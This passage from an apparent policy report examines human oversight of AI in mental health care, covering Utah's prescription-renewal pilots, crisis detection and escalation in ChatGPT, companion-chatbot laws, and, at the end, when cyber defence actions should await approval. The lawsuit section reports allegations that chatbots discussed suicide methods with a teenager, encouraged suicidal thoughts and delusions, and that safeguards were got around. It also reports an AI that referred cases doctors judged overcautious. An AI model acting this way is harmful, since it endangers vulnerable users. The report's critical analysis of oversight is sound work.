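Developers have since worked on these failures. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. In conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the rate rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose the conversations because earlier models had trouble with them, so everyday failure rates should be much lower. It also decided what counted as intended behavior and used an automated grader. Several generations of models have since replaced that version of GPT-5. The results still show that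 a failure rate measured on one model can be out of date within months, which is a problem for any law or clinic policy that relies on it.

A treatment chatbot also differs from its underlying model because the developer adds instructions, filters and a crisis protocol, any of which can make it safer or worse. Most test messages contain an obvious sign of danger, but a therapist might notice that a client has mentioned giving away his belongings in three separate conversations, none of which would look alarming by itself. To test whether a chatbot notices such patterns, researchers would need conversations that run over weeks.

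### Approving every output

In the most cautious design, a person checks everything before the patient receives it. This suits the clinic's treatment plans, because the therapist has time to compare each draft with the notes and correct it.

Checking every reply is harder in a live conversation. Suppose a therapist needs thirty seconds to read a message and check the proposed reply, and has ten clients writing at once. Each client waits up to five minutes for a reply, and the therapist makes twenty decisions in ten minutes with no break, which is very likely to cause approval fatigue. A service could reduce the load by limiting its hours, but a chatbot that works only in office hours is less useful to someone who panics at night.

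Approval before delivery also protects patients only if the reviewer catches errors, and the doctors in Biro's study often missed them. So this arrangement may not be safer than Therabot's, where staff read messages later but could see the whole conversation.

### Taking the history but withholding advice

A second design gives the AI the conversation and keeps the advice for a doctor. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) tested it in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical consultations. It works as follows:

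1. The patient describes the problem in a text chat, and AMIE asks follow-up questions.
2. A separate part of the system checks each message for individual medical advice and rewrites any message that contains it.
3. AMIE writes up the history, with a proposed diagnosis, a proposed plan and a draft message to the patient.
4. A primary care doctor reads the write-up, edits it and decides whether to send the message or speak to the patient directly.

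The doctor doesn't have to be present during the chat, so one doctor can serve patients who write at different times. Patients get an immediate response to every message, but the doctor must approve anything that could count as a diagnosis or treatment before they see it.

The researchers compared AMIE with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and with primary care doctors, in 60 invented cases with actors playing the patients. The clinicians all had to take histories without giving advice. Independent doctors rated AMIE's histories, summaries and proposed plans higher than the clinicians', and the final decisions were better when a supervising doctor had reviewed AMIE's work instead of theirs. Reviewing a case took less time than a full consultation had in earlier research.

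The comparison wasn't quite fair to the clinicians, who normally give advice as they go and had no training in this unusual way of working. The study also had no real patients, and no group in which AMIE sent its plans without review. It therefore supports the claim that this division of labour is practical more strongly than the claim that the doctor's check made patients safer.

Psychiatric assessment would be a natural next use, since it consists largely of taking a history. In therapy, gathering information is harder to separate from treatment. When a client says that his father never visited him in hospital, asking "How did you feel about that?" does both. A system allowed only to ask questions couldn't comfort a grieving client, and under the Illinois law even reflecting his feelings back to him counts as therapeutic communication. If the client reveals a plan to kill himself, the system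 would need a crisis protocol that brings in a person immediately, because the response can't wait for a doctor to approve it in the morning.

### Review that shrinks

In the third design, a doctor approves everything at first, and oversight loosens as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this for prescriptions. The state signs temporary agreements not to enforce certain licensing rules against a company, but patients keep their right to sue.

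The first of these pilots went live in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. Its system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric ones, for people who already take them. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the workflow. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label, and the system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database. It asks her about her health and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change her treatment.

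Two later pilots use the same idea. Legion Health, an online psychiatry clinic, has an agreement covering only psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's system writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The table shows how each company's review is supposed to shrink. The Doctronic figures come from Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits.

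| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the AI may do** | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Prescribe and renew acne creams and gels |
| **Doctor approves first** | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| **Doctor reviews afterwards** | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, daily |
| **Doctor reviews a sample** | From then on | From then on, monthly | From then on, weekly |

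Accounts of Doctronic's second phase differ. Healthesystems describes a review of every renewal, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch.

Fierce Healthcare also reports Doctronic's results for the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other six. They thought about nine of the 28 referrals were too cautious. In all, the doctors and the AI disagreed on about 15 requests in 100, mostly because the AI was more cautious than the doctors.

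Doctronic's agreement rate for renewals was 91%. It rose to 97% after a second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had declined to approve. Because the second doctor saw only those cases, the extra review could raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have sent the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case from information that the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new side effect, neither its recommendation nor the doctor's review would have accounted for it. A doctor who approves renewals by habit also produces a very high agreement rate, and under this design a high rate is the reason to stop checking. A company could avoid this by hiding the AI's recommendation until the doctor has recorded a decision.

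Utah has responded to some of these problems by beginning an outside evaluation and removing one drug from Doctronic's list, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides. The slides also report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a useful benchmark because no system can agree with every doctor when the doctors disagree.

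About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the state concluded that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to ordinary users. The state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

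**Psychiatric drugs.** Legion's pilot is the closest of the three to mental health care. The AI may renew drugs such as the SSRIs that doctors prescribe for depression and anxiety, but only for stable patients. It may not renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or antipsychotics. The system must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

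Doctors must also agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have fallen well short. Legion handles a narrower range of drugs and patients, which should make the targets easier to reach.

Passing does not prove that a company's system is very safe. With four disagreements in 250, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. If no patient came to serious harm in 1,250 cases, the true rate of harm could still be about one in 400. That risk may be acceptable for a renewal that would otherwise lapse, because stopping an SSRI suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and a relapse. But it means the monthly samples must be checked for harm as well as for whether the system still works as it did.

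The questions about suicidal thoughts are a weak point, because a patient who learns that a truthful answer will delay her prescription has a reason to lie. She might also lie to a busy doctor who renews by phone, so the pilot should be compared with the renewals patients get now, many of which involve no conversation. A long appointment with a psychiatrist would catch more, but the patients this pilot is meant for often can't get one.

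In early December, Legion still described the pilot as planned, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone who wants evidence on psychiatric renewals will therefore have to wait or ask Doctronic to publish its results for psychiatric drugs separately.

Critics of Doctronic's pilot include the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which complained in April that the state had told it about the pilot only after the agreement was in place, and asked for the pilot to be suspended. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They argued that a doctor should use a prescription renewal to reassess the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure that the drug still works.

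The state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), emphasised that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the objection for the first phase but not the later phases, which are the point of the pilot. The board's case would be stronger if doctors regularly did all of this at renewal. Doctronic's proposal claims that doctors often renew without contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks a fixed set of questions could be an improvement.

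TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, worries that once a system is in use, its maker may change it substantially without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has already said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would fix some of the overcautious referrals, but the agreement rates from the first phase would then describe only the earlier version. Utah could deal with this by sending a company back to an earlier phase after a major change.

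**Utah's draft definition of review.** On 24 November the state published draft legislation that would treat the phases of such pilots very differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises it. Review would be meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and can change or reject it. The draft lists five things that don't count:

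- looking at only some of the outputs;
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received;
- making sure merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the form;
- a default under which the output goes out if the clinician does nothing;
- review by a clinician whose workload, time or information doesn't allow a proper judgement of each output.

Only the first phase of the pilots would pass. Systems that act before a clinician reviews their output could still operate, but only under a temporary agreement with the state. The fifth item is the most unusual because it makes workload part of the definition, which neither the Illinois law nor the EU's AI Act does explicitly. The draft doesn't forbid lighter review, but it prevents companies from mislabeling it.

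### The FDA

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and software that treats a disease can be a medical device under federal law. In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisory committee on digital health how to regulate generative AI devices for mental health. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression who has refused therapy. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) contains the committee's advice.

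The committee saw benefits, particularly earlier access to therapy in rural areas. It wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient before prescribing the chatbot, partly to rule out physical causes, and to agree on a plan with the patient in case symptoms got worse. It also suggested a one-tap button for reaching help and a way for the prescriber to see how the patient was using the chatbot. These measures would involve the prescriber mainly before treatment starts and when something goes wrong, and wouldn't require a clinician to read each message.

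Members became more cautious when the FDA described a version that diagnoses and treats depression with no clinician involved. They were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and they wanted independent investigators to run long trials. They also doubted that people on a waiting list were a suitable comparison group, and suggested that an autonomous device might have to perform as well as one with human involvement.

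Trials so far have not compared AI mental health care with and without a clinician watching. A trial of ordinary size could compare the effects on symptoms, but comparing rates of serious harm would require a far larger one. If one patient in 1,000 came to serious harm with supervision and two in 1,000 without it, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Either trial would also raise an ethical problem, because clinicians would have to leave half the participants unwatched. In a more practical trial, clinicians would watch one group closely, automatic alerts would bring in a person for the other, and researchers would continue to collect data after the device goes on sale.

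In December 2025, when Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) reviewed the meeting, the FDA had not approved any generative AI tool for mental health. That month, the agency announced a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected makers of digital health devices, including some for behavioural health, supply them to certain Medicare patients before authorisation while collecting data on results. This resembles Utah's approach of allowing people to use a product to learn whether it works.

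The FDA has also signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But that doesn't settle whether the pilots comply with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system raises the question of whether it is a medical device that needs FDA review. The same question arises for a system that renews antidepressants. If the answer is yes, the state's agreement does not protect the company from a stricter FDA in the future.

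## Who steps in when someone in distress is talking to a chatbot?

When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, software usually responds first, and often no person does. The software displays a crisis line number and changes what the chatbot writes. Staff may then read the conversation to decide whether to alert a relative or friend, but they don't normally join it.

### How many people turn to chatbots for support

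Surveys ask about emotional support in different ways, so their figures vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that about a third of British adults surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4% did so daily. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked Americans aged 12 to 21 a narrower question in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Current numbers are probably higher.

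These conversations are a small share of chatbot use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection.

A much smaller group is in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI said this initial estimate could change materially. The estimate also leaves out people who only hint at their intent.

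### Why nobody approves each message

Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If a reviewer needed half a minute for each reply, approving them all would take 150 million hours a week, or 3.75 million people working 40 hours each. Approving only the replies about relationships and personal reflection would still take about 71,000 people. The service would have to pick out those conversations in advance, but a conversation about homework can turn into one about suicide.

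If a person had to approve the chatbot's replies, the grieving man would lose his privacy as well as the instant answers. As far as he knows, nobody else is reading what he writes now.

Small services have come closer to checking every message. In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the online peer support service Koko, announced that about 4,000 people had received messages written with help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The AI drafted a reply, which a human supporter could edit or discard before sending. Morris reported that recipients rated these messages higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half.

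Koko withdrew the feature anyway. According to Morris, the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them. His account was an announcement, not a controlled trial, but it suggests that human approval has limits. A supporter can stop a harmful message, but approving a machine-written one may not make its sympathy feel like a person's. Critics also objected that Koko had experimented on people in distress without proper consent.

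The HAILEY trial, also from 2023, reversed the roles. Sharma, Lin and colleagues recruited 300 supporters from TalkLife, another peer support platform, to write replies to existing posts. Half of the supporters had an AI system that suggested ways to make their replies more empathic. Empathy scores were about 20% higher with the suggestions, and about 39% higher among supporters who said they found the work difficult. The trial didn't measure whether anyone in distress felt better. It also needed a volunteer for every conversation, whereas companion chatbots are designed to work without one.

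### From detection to a phone call

Without approval, a service has to notice danger during the conversation. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how it does this. The table lists the steps, ordered by how far each reaches beyond the conversation. Most conversations that trigger the first step never reach the last.

| Step | What happens in ChatGPT | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
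| **Detection** | Software looks for signs of self-harm | Nowhere |
| **Changed reply** | The chatbot tries to calm the user and encourages them to seek help | Nowhere |
| **Hotline referral** | The user sees a local crisis line | At the crisis line, if the user contacts it |
| **Staff review** | Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation | Before any alert goes to a trusted contact |
| **Alert** | A trusted contact or parent receives a short notice | The contact decides what to do |
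| **Police** | OpenAI notifies police of an imminent threat to other people | Staff investigate first |

The changed reply can come from a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to send conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason longer before answering, because those models applied its safety guidelines more consistently. The switch happens within the conversation and needs no staff, so it can reach every user the detector flags.

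At OpenAI, staff step in mainly when the company is considering whether to tell someone else about a user's distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name one other adult as a contact, who must accept the invitation. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a notice that self-harm came up, with advice on how to talk about it but no transcript.

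The trusted contact feature therefore involves a person in the alert but not in the chatbot's replies. This protects the user's privacy against false alarms, but an hour is a long time in a crisis, and a friend may be asleep when the notice arrives.

It also works only if the user has named someone. The grieving man may have nobody to name, and people in that position are among those most likely to confide in a chatbot. If he has no trusted contact, ChatGPT can urge him to call a crisis line or the emergency services, but OpenAI doesn't describe its staff contacting anyone for him.

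Parents can link their account to their teenager's and receive alerts when software and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The document mentions contacting the police only in cases of imminent and credible risk to other people. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The following month, it made an exception for users under 18, saying it would contact the authorities if a child was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents.

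Other companies rely on similar first steps. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that a detector in its Claude app shows a banner with crisis lines when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm.

### What a detector would find among a million users

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 weekly users, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are at risk. Its detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These rates are assumptions, not measurements of any real product.

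The detector flags 1,350 of the people at risk and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. That makes 11,335 flags, of which about 12% are correct. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 945 hours a week, enough work for 24 full-time staff.

The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but most of its flags are wrong because people who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The next table covers other detectors.

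| Sensitivity and specificity | People flagged | People at risk missed | Flags that are correct | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 99% | 11,335 | 150 | 12% | 945 hours |
| 90% and 99.9% | about 2,350 | 150 | 57% | 196 hours |
| 70% and 99.9% | about 2,050 | 450 | 51% | 171 hours |

The second detector is simply better. The third is what a company might get by making the first stricter, so that it flags only the clearest cases. Review time falls by more than 80%, but three times as many people at risk go unnoticed.

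With 800 million users, the first detector would produce about 9 million flags a week, and reviewing them would take nearly 19,000 people. OpenAI describes its reviewers for trusted contacts as a small team, so they must see a far smaller share of users, either because few people have named a contact or because the threshold for review is much stricter.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise 80% of the people at risk whom the first detector flagged, and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. They would send 1,080 justified alerts and about 500 needless ones, so 68% of alerts would be correct instead of 12%. But the number of people at risk whom nobody acts on would rise from 150 to 420. Approval fatigue would probably make reviewers miss even more people, since almost nine in ten cases in the queue are false alarms.

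A service can reduce this trade-off by handling each step differently. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a sensitive detector can trigger it automatically. Contacting a relative can do more harm, which is a good reason to have a person check first.

### Missed cases, privacy and police visits

OpenAI acknowledges that some people at risk never write a message that is alarming on its own, and that the risk shows only in a pattern across conversations. To find such patterns, a detector has to keep and analyse more of what people write. Catching more cases this way therefore reduces privacy, even before any staff member reads the messages.

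Staff review has greater drawbacks. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, but a user may still feel betrayed to learn that a stranger has read the conversation. If people expect strangers to read their conversations, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the detector will miss them. The trusted contact feature reduces the problem because users opt in beforehand, know who will be told about them and can switch it off.

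Sending the police is the most intrusive step. Officers may arrive armed and with little mental health training, and a visit can end in forced hospitalisation, injury or, in rare cases, the death of the person they came to help. If a service sent the police to everyone the first detector flagged, it would cause about seven needless visits for every one to a person at risk. Even a correct flag doesn't show that the danger is immediate. But a company that never calls for emergency help may leave someone to die after they have described exactly what they are about to do. Sending the police only when a person decides that the danger is immediate would avoid most of the needless visits, but the company would also need to know where the user is.

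### State companion chatbot laws

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require the provider to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a crisis protocol, which is a fixed procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help.

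New York's law came first, in November 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it requires "reasonable measures" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and reminders that the user is not talking to a human. California followed in January 2026 with SB 243. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the wording of California's law beside that of the laws in Oregon and Washington. Providers in California may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a crisis protocol that includes referral to a crisis line. They must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts and publish their protocol details.

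None of these four states requires a person to join the conversation. Washington's law accepts "automated or human-mediated responses", so software alone is enough. Oregon comes closest to requiring more. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis line number, the provider must have a further intervention based on clinical best practice. Gluck points out that the law doesn't define this intervention. A company could bring in a counsellor or have the chatbot repeat the referral more firmly.

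Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. These procedures could involve staff, but Tobey and colleagues don't mention any requirement that a person take part. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) says typical state protocols include crisis line referrals or escalation to human moderators, so staff involvement is only one option. The human help that the laws guarantee usually comes from outside the company. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) presents Oregon's law as a way to connect young people to human care, and the main connection is to the national 988 crisis line.

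A referral helps only if the person uses it. From July 2027, chatbot providers in California must report each year how many referrals they issued, but not how many people used them. A high number of referrals could mean that many users were in distress or that the distress detector was too sensitive. A company could learn more by asking a sample of users afterwards whether they had contacted anyone.

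The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. California's and Washington's definitions depend on what a system can do, so a general assistant that sustains a relationship with a user may count. Oregon's is narrower. It covers systems that are designed to simulate companionship and that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. All three laws would probably cover the grieving man's companion chatbot, but Oregon's might not apply if he confided in a general assistant instead.

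A California bill, AB 1988, would go further by having a chatbot pause after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours and direct the user to the 988 line, according to California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026). A pause would stop a chatbot that was making things worse, and might prompt the user to call. But it would also cut off someone who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts, possibly for the first time, and discourage them from doing so again. A pause would be easier to defend if a counsellor took over the conversation.

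### China's rules on human takeover

A Chinese draft regulation from December 2025 covered AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. If a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm, the draft required a "manual takeover of the conversation" by a person, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026) in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. They called the requirement striking and logistically complicated. They also cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

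The final rules dropped the demand. They took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Article 13 sets out what replaced the demand, according to the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation such as a suicide attempt, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

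The draft required only minors and elderly people to give a contact when they registered. Under Article 12 of the final rules, providers must require users in general to supply their age and details such as a guardian or emergency contact. China's rules therefore now rely on someone the user knows outside the conversation, instead of a stranger joining it. OpenAI's trusted contact feature is similar but optional for users.

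Article 13 doesn't require a person to check the case before the provider contacts anyone. An automatic message might comply, but with a detector like the first one above, such messages would wrongly alarm nearly 10,000 families for every million users. The rule applies only when the danger is clear, which should reduce that number, and a cautious provider would add its own review. A provider that contacts nobody risks a modest fine. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation leads to harm to someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

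### Lawsuits over deaths

US companies face less prescriptive rules but a greater risk of being sued. In the first widely reported case, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a character that encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The parties have since settled, as Singer and Sheehan note, so no court decided whether the companies were responsible. In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

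The case most directly relevant to escalation is Matthew and Maria Raine's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The parents allege that the chatbot discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nobody stepped in.

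OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It argued that Adam had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' figures could be correct. If so, detection and referral worked repeatedly, but no person who could have helped him found out. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents the month after the Raines sued, but these would have reached Adam's parents only if they had linked their account to his.

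Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the claims. The danger would have been harder to detect in this case, because a user with delusions may never mention suicide. In September 2026, Tobey and colleagues reported that individuals and state attorneys general were still filing cases over self-harm, violence and emotional dependency.

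The families have also influenced legislation. A photograph in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine at an event in California on 10 September 2026, the day the state enacted new laws on children's use of social media and chatbots. The laws include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

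### Dependence and loneliness

A particular message triggers a crisis protocol, but dependence on a chatbot develops gradually and may never produce such a message. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It estimated the same share for suicidal planning, though the two groups only partly overlap.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to another person did. But when Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use,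 so loneliness may have led to heavy use, heavy use to loneliness, or both.

The two findings are compatible. A chatbot could comfort the grieving man every evening and still give him less reason to ring his sister, and a reviewer who had to approve each reply would find nothing to reject.

Regulators have mostly responded with reminders. California requires providers to remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and China requires a reminder for every two hours of continuous use. China also forbids providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact. Reminders may help someone who has lost track of time, but a man who talks to his chatbot for ninety minutes every night would never see one. Noticing that he has stopped mentioning his friends would require a person or system to follow his conversations over months, which is far more surveillance than checking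 for suicidal messages.

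## Which cyber defence actions should wait for a person?

A cyber defence action should wait for a person if acting on a false alarm would do more harm than a real attack would do during the delay. Isolating an office laptop should therefore rarely wait, but shutting down a server that a whole bank or hospital depends on often should. The decision can also change with the time of night, because it depends on how quickly a reviewer can respond.

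### How a security team works

A large organisation's security team usually works in a security operations centre, where analysts watch the organisation's computers around the clock. Software on laptops, servers and email systems records events and raises an alert when something looks suspicious, such as a login from a new country or a program changing thousands of files. A first-line analyst decides whether the alert deserves attention. If it does, a more experienced colleague investigates how the intruder got in and how far they have gone. The team then contains the attack, removes the intruder and restores the damaged systems.

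Other staff install patches, updates that fix security flaws, ideally before an attacker uses those flaws. Anyone who finds a new flaw in another organisation's software normally reports it privately to the maker, so the maker can have a patch ready before the details become public.

AI now helps with all of this work. The table shows a typical division of labour, though organisations differ.

| Task | What AI often does alone | What a person usually approves |
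|---|---|---|
| **Sorting alerts** | Groups related alerts, closes obvious false alarms and ranks the rest | The rules for what the AI may close |
| **Investigating** | Searches records, reconstructs events and drafts a summary | The conclusion about what happened |
| **Containment** | Blocks an email, isolates a laptop or locks an account | Disconnecting a system that many people rely on |
| **Patching** | Ranks flaws by urgency and schedules routine updates | Updates to critical servers |
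| **Reporting flaws** | Searches code, tests suspected flaws and drafts a report | Sending the report, and accepting a fix into the software |

Organisations mostly let AI read and rank alerts without approval, because a poor summary wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. They require a person's approval when the AI would change something that other people are using. Closing an alert doesn't fit this pattern, because it changes nothing that anyone can see, but if the alert was real, the intruder stays in the network and nobody is looking for them.

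### Sorting and investigating alerts

Teams let AI close alerts because there are too many for people to read, and most are harmless. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found from interviews and a survey that many of the alerts analysts dismiss are technically correct. The software had detected something unusual, but the cause was innocent, such as an administrator doing maintenance.

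In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023), one group of participants judged alerts of which 50% were false, and for a second group 86% were false. The second group was 40% slower. When its members called an alert real, they were right 47% less often than the first group, but they caught about as many of the real attacks.

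The drop in correct calls is partly due to the second group having fewer real attacks to find. Suppose someone catches 80% of real attacks and mistakes 20% of false alarms for attacks. Their reports of an attack would be right about half as often in the second group as in the first. The lost time is better evidence for letting AI remove false alarms first.

Mistakes are hard to find among the alerts the AI has closed. Suppose it closes 10,000 alerts in a month, ten of which were real attacks. An analyst who rereads a random 200 has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Security teams already stage mock attacks to test their defences, and they can use these exercises to see whether the AI closes alerts it should have passed on.

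The best evidence on how analysts use AI in investigations comes from *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), which examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. They mostly asked it to explain unfamiliar commands or improve their writing. Only about 4% of questions asked for a verdict, such as whether a file was malicious. The analysts kept the decision for themselves even though no rule required it. However, they were using an older model, and people may ask for more verdicts as the answers improve.

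Studies of speed are more favourable to AI, but companies that sell it produced most of them. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Microsoft researchers Bono and Xu found that organisations resolved incidents about 30% faster after adopting the company's security assistant. These organisations had chosen to adopt it, so other improvements may explain part of the gain. In a randomised trial that Microsoft published the same year, experienced analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with the assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of 148 analysts, was sponsored by a company that sells AI investigators. It reported that analysts finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate with AI.

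These gains are plausible because much of an investigation is searching records. But the figures don't measure how often an analyst would notice that the AI had reached the wrong conclusion, which matters most when a person has to approve a shutdown based on its summary.

### The cost of waiting to contain an attack

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *h* the damage that a real attack does per minute, *t* the number of minutes before a reviewer decides, and *c* the cost of containing a false alarm. Assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly. If the team waits, it loses *h* × *t* when the attack is real and nothing when it isn't, so waiting costs *p* × *h* × *t* on average. If the program acts at once, the team pays only for false alarms, which cost (1 − *p*) × *c* on average. Acting at once is therefore better when:

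*p* × *h* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose 90% of alerts of a certain kind are real, an attack does $2,000 of damage a minute, and approval takes 15 minutes. The table compares a laptop with a company's payment server.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of containing a false alarm** | $500 | $400,000 |
| **Average cost of waiting** | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| **Average cost of acting at once** | $50 | $40,000 |
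| **Better choice** | Act at once | Wait |
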